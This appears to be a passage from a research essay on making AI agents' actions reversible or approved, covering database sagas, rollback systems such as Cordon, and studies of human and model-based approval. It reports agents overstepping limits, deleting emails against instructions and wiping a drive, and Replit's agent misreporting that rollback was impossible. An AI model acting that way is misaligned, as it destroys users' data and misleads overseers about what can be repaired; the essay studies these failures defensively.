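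Users who keep running into refusals also loosen their rules, and the software can make this easy. In AgentScope, a framework for building agents, a user who approves an action can accept a suggested rule that lets identical calls run without further approval. Such a narrow rule is fairly safe. It would be much riskier if approving one new lawyer led to a rule allowing email to any outside address, since that would undo rule 4.

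Users would be more likely to turn off some rules in the email example than others. Few people need an assistant to delete mail permanently, so rule 2 could stay in place for years without bothering anyone. Rule 4 interrupts the user for every new correspondent, so a salesperson might switch it off within a day.

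## The case for making actions slow or reversible

Each check described so far lets some mistakes through. Even rule 5, which stops an email that would reveal several outside firms' addresses to one another, exists only because someone foresaw that mistake. Advocates of reversible actions accept that unwanted actions will happen and try to make them easy to undo.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people judge a result more easily than a forecast. A user who opens a tidied folder may see at once that the holiday photos are missing, but could easily overlook the same loss in a list of 200 proposed file moves. *GoEX* compares this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably better than checking the recipe, but concedes that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

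An assistant also needs to ask less often when its actions can be reversed. If an unwanted email to an outsider is as bad as 1,000 interruptions, the assistant should ask unless it is 99.9% sure. If a delay lets the user stop nine out of ten unwanted emails without effort or harm, an unwanted email is only as bad as 100 interruptions on average, and the assistant should ask unless it is 99% sure.

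### What databases do with actions nobody can undo

Database designers faced this problem decades before language models. They group steps into a transaction, which the database either completes in full or cancels, leaving no changes. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, estimated that even on a nearly perfect machine at least one transaction in 100 would fail, because people enter wrong data or lack authorisation. The database therefore always needs to be able to undo a transaction's steps.

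Gray divided actions by whether they must or can be undone. If a transaction fails, the database can ignore "unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file, but must reverse "protected" ones, such as changing a record. "Real" actions, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone.

To reverse protected actions, the database keeps a log of the old and new values of everything it changes. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth. The string let Theseus retrace his steps, but some actions, like killing the Minotaur, can't be undone.

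The database logs a real action, such as dispensing cash, and carries it out only when the transaction commits, that is, when all the other steps have succeeded and the result becomes final. Each waiting action has a number so that a machine that crashes and restarts doesn't dispense the cash twice.

Fault-tolerant computing has a similar rule. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. A system that crashes goes back to its last saved state, so a cash machine that pays a customer and crashes before recording the payment will restart as if the customer were still waiting for the money. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the "output commit problem" in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*.

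Sending an email is a real action in Gray's sense. But these rules protect against crashes and failed steps, and nothing crashed when ChatGPT wrote to the three lawyers. A database would have committed that email at once. An assistant has to wait until someone or something has also checked that the user wants the result.

### Sagas

Some tasks can't wait for a single commit at the end. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel. Each booking is final for the company that accepts it, so if the customer cancels the trip, the agent has to cancel every booking separately. Gray proposed recording, for each completed step, the name of an action that would compensate for it. As a last resort, that action could be a message telling a human, "Help, I can't handle this".

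In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave such chains the name "sagas". A saga pairs each step with a compensating action. If the third step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps already done, latest first:

book flight → book car → hotel booking fails → cancel car → cancel flight

Unlike a transaction, the saga as a whole isn't all-or-nothing. Other people can see the flight booking while the saga is still running, and may act on it.

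For the same reason, compensating for an action is different from restoring the old value. Suppose a shop has ten lamps and an assistant reserves one, leaving nine. Another customer then reserves one, leaving eight. If the assistant's order fails and the software resets the count to ten, it wipes out the other customer's reservation. The right compensation is to add one, which gives nine. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, use a similar case to show why a system often can't simply restore old data. In their experience, about 10% of a business application's code moves a task forward and the other 90% handles errors.

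### Drafts, outboxes, trash and snapshots

An assistant's harness can borrow most of this. A draft is the simplest form of held output.

An outbox with a delay sends each message after a set time unless the user stops it. Gmail's Undo Send works this way. After the user clicks Send, Gmail holds the message for between 5 and 30 seconds, depending on the settings, and offers a button to cancel it. Once the message has gone out, the feature can't retrieve it. A harness could hold an assistant's emails for longer, perhaps ten minutes, and notify the user of what is about to happen, for example that three lawyers will receive one message with all their addresses on it.

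For deletions, the harness can give the model only a function that moves items to the trash. According to Wang and colleagues, the OpenClaw agent that ignored Summer Yue's instruction irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails before she could stop it. If the agent had only been able to move them to the trash, she could have restored them.

A snapshot is a copy of files or data made before the assistant starts work. It has to be stored where the assistant can't reach it. At PocketOS, the backups disappeared with the database. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends read-only backups, along with logs that record each operation before it runs.

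A trial run shows the effect of an action before it happens. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran commands in a sealed copy of a project, but that method doesn't work for email. Patil and colleagues suggest that online services should offer "dry runs", in which a program submits a request and gets back a preview of the outcome. Some services for managing computers already offer them. For the lawyers' email, a mail service's dry run could list who would see whose address.

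### A room, a calendar entry and ten guests

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a meeting room, put the meeting in the user's calendar and email ten guests. The steps can run in any order, and the second one may fail after the first has succeeded:

| First step | What remains if step two fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Add the calendar entry | An entry only the user can see | Delete it |
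| Book the room | A booking nobody will use | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Email the guests | Ten people expecting a meeting | Write to all ten again |

If step two fails, starting with the calendar leaves the least to repair. (The entry must not list the guests yet, because many calendar programs send out invitations as soon as it does.)

But the steps aren't equally likely to fail. Someone else may already have the room, while a calendar rarely refuses an entry. Say that the booking fails 10% of the time and the other two steps 1% each, that deleting the entry costs the user 1 unit of trouble, cancelling the room 5 and correcting the emails 100, and that the assistant undoes everything when a step fails. All these numbers are invented. The average repair for each order is the chance of each failure multiplied by the cost of undoing the steps before it:

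calendar, room, email: 0.99 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.01 × 6 ≈ 0.15

room, calendar, email: 0.90 × 0.01 × 5 + 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 6 ≈ 0.10

email, room, calendar: 0.99 × 0.10 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.01 × 105 ≈ 10.8

Booking the room first is slightly better, because if the riskiest step fails at the start, there is nothing to undo. The difference is small compared with the harm from sending the emails first, which is about 100 times as great. Stonebraker and colleagues state the general rule that a step nobody can undo must come last. A task with two such steps must be split into two tasks.

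If the email appears to fail after the other steps have succeeded, the assistant should usually try again instead of cancelling the room. But the mail service may have sent the email and the confirmation may have been lost, in which case a second attempt gives ten guests two invitations. Some services prevent this by accepting an identifying number with each request and ignoring any request that repeats a number. If the service doesn't do this, the harness should check the sent folder before it tries again.

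*UndoBench* (2026) tests agents at this moment, after the outside service has made a change and before the confirmation arrives. An agent that fails such a test may be bad at recovering, or it may have been unable to do the task in the first place. The benchmark therefore separates the two:

P(success after a fault) = P(success after a fault, if able) × P(able) + P(success after a fault, if unable) × P(unable)

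Suppose an agent can do 60% of the tasks and recovers in half of those, but never succeeds at the other 40%. Its recovery rate is 50%, but its overall success rate is only 30%. A designer who sees only the overall rate might buy a better model when the harness needs a better way to check what has already happened.

### GoEx, an early proposal

In April 2024, Patil and colleagues at UC Berkeley built GoEx, a program that runs a model's actions and can reverse some of them. Their running example is an assistant that is supposed to email the user's boss but sends a sensitive message to the wrong person.

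GoEx pairs each action with an undo action, such as deleting a Slack message after posting it. A developer can supply the pairs, or a model can propose them. GoEx records whether a proposed undo worked, so that, in the researchers' words, the model can be "wrong at most once", though that one failure could still come when undoing the action matters.

For databases, GoEx lets the user choose between two methods. The first keeps the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees that the change can be undone but slows everything down and can make other users wait. The second commits the change and has a model write the command that reverses it. This is faster, but the command may be wrong, so GoEx first tests it on a small imitation of the database.

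For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues proposed limiting the possible damage, for instance by letting the assistant read email but not send it. Their own example, the email sent to the wrong person, is one such action. The paper offers a design but no measurements. GoEx also chose permissions crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service, such as Slack, and releasing only that service's credentials.

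### Rollback systems of 2025 and 2026

*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that apply the older database ideas more fully. SagaLLM, from 2025, has a model write the compensating actions when it plans the task, and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken, and a separate "undo agent" reverses them, starting with the most recent.

The most detailed results come from *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent's file edits and deletions go into a private copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Emails and other messages go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both.

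Checking at the end can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads an error log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may give away the key.

Chen and colleagues ran 45 tasks in which an agent would do something against policy, such as leaking a secret or deleting too many files. Without protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five too late. Cordon, the researchers' own system, stopped all 45. The researchers also designed the tasks, which match the risks that Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score is only weak evidence of how Cordon would handle mistakes nobody has written a rule for. Cordon would have held the lawyers' email in its outbox, but would probably then have released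 it, since the message contained no secret and went where the user had asked.

The rollback results are more convincing, because they don't depend on recognising a mistake. In 15 trials of scripted failures, the researchers undid an agent's work and tested whether the task could continue:

| Method | Differences left behind (median) | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git's restore command | 73 | 0 of 15 |
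| Git's reset command | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git's reset and clean commands together | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's ordinary commands restore the files that Git tracks, but leave behind new files that the agent created. Adding the clean command removed those, but didn't repair changed file permissions. A programmer who relies on Git to undo an agent's work may therefore be left with some of the agent's changes.

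Cordon took about four milliseconds to roll back. When a user approved every risky task, the average task took 31 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 26. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Some safeguards slow the system down much more. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) deliberately caused ten types of fault and compared harnesses with different protections. In the cases examined, giving each action a fixed identity and having the outside service ignore repeats prevented duplicates. But without a durable record of actions, the harness could no longer account for some of their effects, and without a step that compared the record with the outside service, it couldn't tell what had happened. The version with all the protections handled actions at about one-seventh the rate of the least protected one. A company running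 thousands of agents would notice that slowdown, but someone whose assistant sends ten emails a day would not.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make things worse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a harness can always roll back by cutting off the latest text, from the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. If the harness returns an agent to the moment before it sent an email, the email is gone from the model's context but still in the recipient's inbox, so the model may send it again. *Atomix* (2026) notes this danger in systems that replay a task from a saved point, and adds that tools without a compensating action (one that reverses or offsets what the tool did) can leave effects behind.

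Few assistants can do any of this with outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and was even rarer for outside effects such as payments. One obstacle is that a harness seldom has information about which actions it can undo. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined how 98,291 tools use the Model Context Protocol's labels. They argue that shared tool interfaces usually don't show whether a harness can hold an action back or compensate for it. A tool labeled "destructive", for example, may still have a perfect undo.

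### What an undo needs

According to Wang and colleagues, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used skips the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Software can rebuild a deleted cache, but the agent's small mistake about the target became a permanent loss because it chose a command that kept no copy. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers can't add an undo afterwards, since an undo depends on what the action left intact.

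*Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies agents' actions by whether they can be undone exactly, can only be compensated for, are difficult to recover from, or are irreversible. It argues that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act without approval. The harness also needs the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way of doing so, and protection for any work that people have done since. In the paper's tests, using these classes to decide when to ask for approval slightly increased the number of requests for harmless actions. So reversibility may make mistakes less harmful without reducing needless approval requests.

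The agent that made the mistake may also be a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It then tried to move each file into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked the agent to put everything back, it searched for the folder it had never created.

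An agent can also wrongly claim that an action can't be undone. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, it told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Ordinary software that keeps its own log and snapshots would have been a better source than the model on whether a rollback was possible.

### Effects on other people

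An email that the wrong person has read "can't be unread", as Vanlightly puts it. A correction takes up more of the recipient's attention and may lead them back to a message they had ignored. If the user had written to the three lawyers to apologise for sharing their names, a lawyer who had never looked at the address line would probably have looked then.

An agent's actions can affect people other than its user. When an agent removed another member from a gym's waiting list, its user could at least ask to have the change undone, but the member who lost the place may not have known whom to ask.

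A place in line is hard to restore, even in principle. Suppose the member was third and two people joined after the removal. Adding the member again puts them at the end, behind both newcomers. Putting them back in third moves everyone behind them down by one, and if a spot has opened in the meantime, someone else may already have taken it. The gym could settle this by hand, but the agent evidently didn't have permission to. A dry run, or a rule against changing other members' bookings, would have been much easier than any repair.

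A delay helps only if someone checks the pending action before it goes through. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked the desktop agent Claude Cowork to tidy up a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. Holding the email to Rob Pike in an outbox for ten minutes would not have stopped it if nobody had been watching. The harness could run the timer only while one of the organisers was at a screen. That would protect strangers from unwanted messages sent overnight, but it would also hold the agent's urgent messages until morning.

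## Whether people catch a bad action when asked to approve it

A ten-minute delay, a folder of drafts and a confirmation box all depend on someone reading the email before it goes out. The five views disagree most about whether people do. Asking the user is the natural safeguard if people read what they approve, because only the user knows what the request meant. Otherwise, asking prevents few mistakes and mainly shifts the blame to the user. In the July case, the user could complain that ChatGPT had put three lawyers in one thread. If the user had first clicked Allow without reading the email, the lawyers would have learned just as much, but the user would have had less reason to complain.

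### What a 97% approval rate proves

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission prompts. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many routine actions stop paying attention to them. In August, it reported an approval rate of 97%.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people catch bad actions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts propose something the user doesn't want. A user who catches every bad action rejects exactly those 30 and so approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad ones. To tell these two users apart, researchers have to know which prompts were bad.

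Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. This is good evidence that they engage with plans instead of approving everything on the screen, but weak evidence that they would notice a mistake in one. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder, and they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

The settings data are more informative, because users can't catch a bad action at a prompt that never appears. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off. As of June, 62% of users had at some point worked in that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands.

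*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user who approves it is approving whatever the script contains.

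### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew which prompt was bad. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

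The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomly assigned who met it late. Fatigue can explain only part of the result, because about 83% of the testers who met the command early still approved it.

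The model and the testers also tended to miss the same commands. The model let 116 through, and the testers stopped only six of those, or 5%. If a person and the model had both checked every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the model alone.

The experiment has serious limits as a guide to email. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Most people can also understand an email more easily than an operating system command. Finally, the planted commands looked dangerous and the lawyers' email did not. Obvious danger favored a reviewer whose known weakness is misjudging what the user agreed to.

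Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative, in a post announcing that the product would become the default. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, though only a very large bias could explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real use helps address the objection that the testers had nothing to lose. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and the rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

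But these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode sessions may well be flagged more often because Claude works for longer without stopping. The comparison supports the experiment, but it isn't sufficient evidence on its own.

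### What the catch rates are worth

When an assistant should ask depends heavily on these rates, because asking always interrupts the user once, and the user still suffers the consequences of any unwanted emails they fail to stop.

Suppose an assistant gets 99% of its emails right and an unwanted email is as bad as 1,000 interruptions. With no check, the average loss per email is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The other rows use the rates from Anthropic's experiment:

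| Check on each email | Unwanted emails stopped | Average loss per email |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| A person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1 + 9.5 = 10.5 |
| A person at the testers' overall rate | 13.6% | 1 + 8.64 = 9.64 |
| A person early in a session | 17% | 1 + 8.3 = 9.3 |
| A perfect reader | 100% | 1 |
| The reviewer model | 89% | 1.1 |

Overall, the testers caught just enough bad actions to make asking for approval worth the interruption. Asking breaks even when users catch 10% of bad actions. After 50 prompts, the tired testers caught fewer than that, so users who are as tired would be better off not being asked.

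The reviewer model's figure doesn't count good emails that the model wrongly blocks, but including them would add little. If the model blocks 0.4% of good emails and each block is as bad as ten interruptions, the loss rises by about 0.04.

Its misses on harder cases matter far more. Anthropic's March test on real overeager actions found that the reviewer missed 17%, which would give a loss of 1.7. On requests that left an important detail open, Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed 81%, which would give a loss of 8.1. The request to email three lawyers was of this type. For such emails, a user would do better than the reviewer by stopping just 29% of the bad ones:

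1 + 10 × (1 − 0.29) = 8.1

The testers were well below 29%, but they were judging commands on someone else's project. It is still unknown whether users reach 29% with their own email.

### Warnings, habits and experience

Research on older software suggests that people may not catch a bad action when asked to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies which found that few people read or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app, and that people accept a consent dialog out of habit if it resembles ones they know. Wang and colleagues also cite research on automation which found that people are less ready to step in when a system has been working well. If an assistant is right 999 times in 1,000, its user also gets almost no practice at refusing.

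People who use agents at work describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

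Even careful people don't review everything closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The type they most often approved this way was access to the internet and connected tools, which would include a mail account.

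Knowing about the danger didn't help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after accounting for how long and how often people had used agents. This suggests that telling users about cases like the lawyers' email won't make them read the next approval screen, though it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

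Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work between two messages from the user.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

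The increase is modest, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. In outside data on Claude Code, *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code they left to the agent. They more often asked for corrections after the turn ended.

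Many interruptions are also unrelated to danger. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Even good supervision of this kind wouldn't protect the lawyers. A programmer who interrupts a bad code change halfway through can usually restore the old version, but an email is sent in a single step, so the user can't interrupt it unless the harness holds it first.

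### Three ways to make approval work

Supporters of confirmation can accept most of this evidence and blame the design. They would ask rarely, show the whole plan instead of one step, and make serious prompts look different from routine ones. They can also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports that recent studies found agents with a person in the loop perform better than fully autonomous ones. But those studies mostly measured how well people and agents complete tasks together, not whether a person stops a bad action at the last moment.

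**Ask rarely.** In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' software, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An assistant that asked about those alone would ask eight questions per 1,000 actions. (For an assistant that mostly handles email, the share would be far higher.)

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the possible effect of such restraint. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. Asking about all 125 test actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while asking about 64% of the actions let through 42%. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even when fresh.

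An experiment with real people is less encouraging. In Yan's simulated day of 18 actions, 34 participants decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. Another 44 participants decided on only ten actions, including all seven excessive ones, after a model let the other eight through. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group, but blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. Both groups approved many excessive actions even though 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Because fatigue wasn't a factor, the experiment can't show how asking less often would affect people's decisions over a working week.

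Participants who had written their own rules and chosen "ask" approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that came up, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action. The two groups didn't see exactly the same mix of prompts, but the rule writers approved each of the seven actions more often. They also felt about as much in control as everyone else, which is worrying if confirmation is supposed to justify holding them responsible.

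Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval screen should show. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so only someone who knows the agent copied the raw rows into that file would see the problem.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

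| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed, for instance, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It did better than the plain log, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference could be chance. The overall trend is much clearer, since people approved fewer than half as many bad requests with the best screen as with the short description, which resembles many current approval prompts.

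Better screens take time to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, so this remedy has to be combined with the first. People can also study a screen closely and still look at the wrong evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected results, but these checks could not have revealed the hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

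People may catch more bad actions when they have something specific to check. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code) were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. A comparable aid for an email would be a line stating that each lawyer will see the other two addresses.

**Serious prompts should look different.** *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three warnings in a study of 303 people working with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. People noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases with a single notice at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious. Even with the alert, three-quarters of the attacks went unnoticed. The alert also relied on software to recognise suspicious output,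 which is hard when the cause is an ordinary mistake rather than an attack.

People sort prompts by how serious they seem. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to change or delete something, or to gain extra privileges, more closely than others. This habit helps with a command that deletes a database, but less with email, because the approval prompt looks the same for a good message and a bad one.

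Across the experiments, people's catch rate ranged from 5% to 76%. The higher figures come from studies in which bad requests were common, making up seven of 18 requests in Yan's study and half in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The lowest comes from testers who met one bad command after 50 or more prompts. Rarity may explain the gap, because people who have just refused one request have a reason to read the next. But the studies also differed in their participants, their tasks and how clearly they described each action, so we don't yet know how much of the gap rarity explains. With a good assistant, bad emails would be rarer than bad requests were in any of these experiments.

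### An experiment on outgoing messages

None of these studies measured how often people stop a bad email of their own when bad emails are rare. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a suitable way to test human approval, which is to slip in materially wrong proposals, block them before they take effect, and record how many the reviewers detect. The test would also record how long reviewers take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them.

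For email, 1,200 people could use an assistant with their own accounts, sending about ten messages a day. In one message out of 200, the harness would show a wrong version and hold it back whatever the user decided. Each person would meet about one planted mistake in 20 days. The researchers could divide the participants at random into four groups of 300:

| Group | When the assistant asks | What the screen shows |
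|---|---|---|
| A | Before every email | A short description |
| B | Before every email | The full email, with a warning about who will see what |
| C | Only before email to new or several outside recipients | A short description |
| D | Only before email to new or several outside recipients | The full email, with the same warning |

A planted mistake would count as missed if the assistant didn't ask the user about the email containing it. With 300 mistakes per group, each catch rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the testers' 13.6% from the 29% a user would need to outperform the reviewer model on vague requests.

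A reviewer model should judge the same emails, and the results would depend heavily on which mistakes are planted. A model can recognise a password left in the text, but a message to the wrong Anna, or one that tells a client a price the user hadn't meant to reveal yet, may be obvious only to the user. Half the planted mistakes should be ones that only the user is likely to catch, because they are the reason for asking the user at all.

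Participants would have to consent to planted mistakes, and knowing about them would probably make people more careful than usual, so the measured catch rates would be closer to an upper limit. If participants still missed nearly all the private mistakes in groups B and D, better screens and fewer questions would not make confirmation an effective safeguard. That result would also weaken the argument that the responsible person should decide, since someone who approves an email without reading it has hardly decided anything. If participants caught most of these mistakes, the testers' 13.6% would reflect the coding commands more than the people, and a reviewer model would be a poor replacement for the user's own check of the email.
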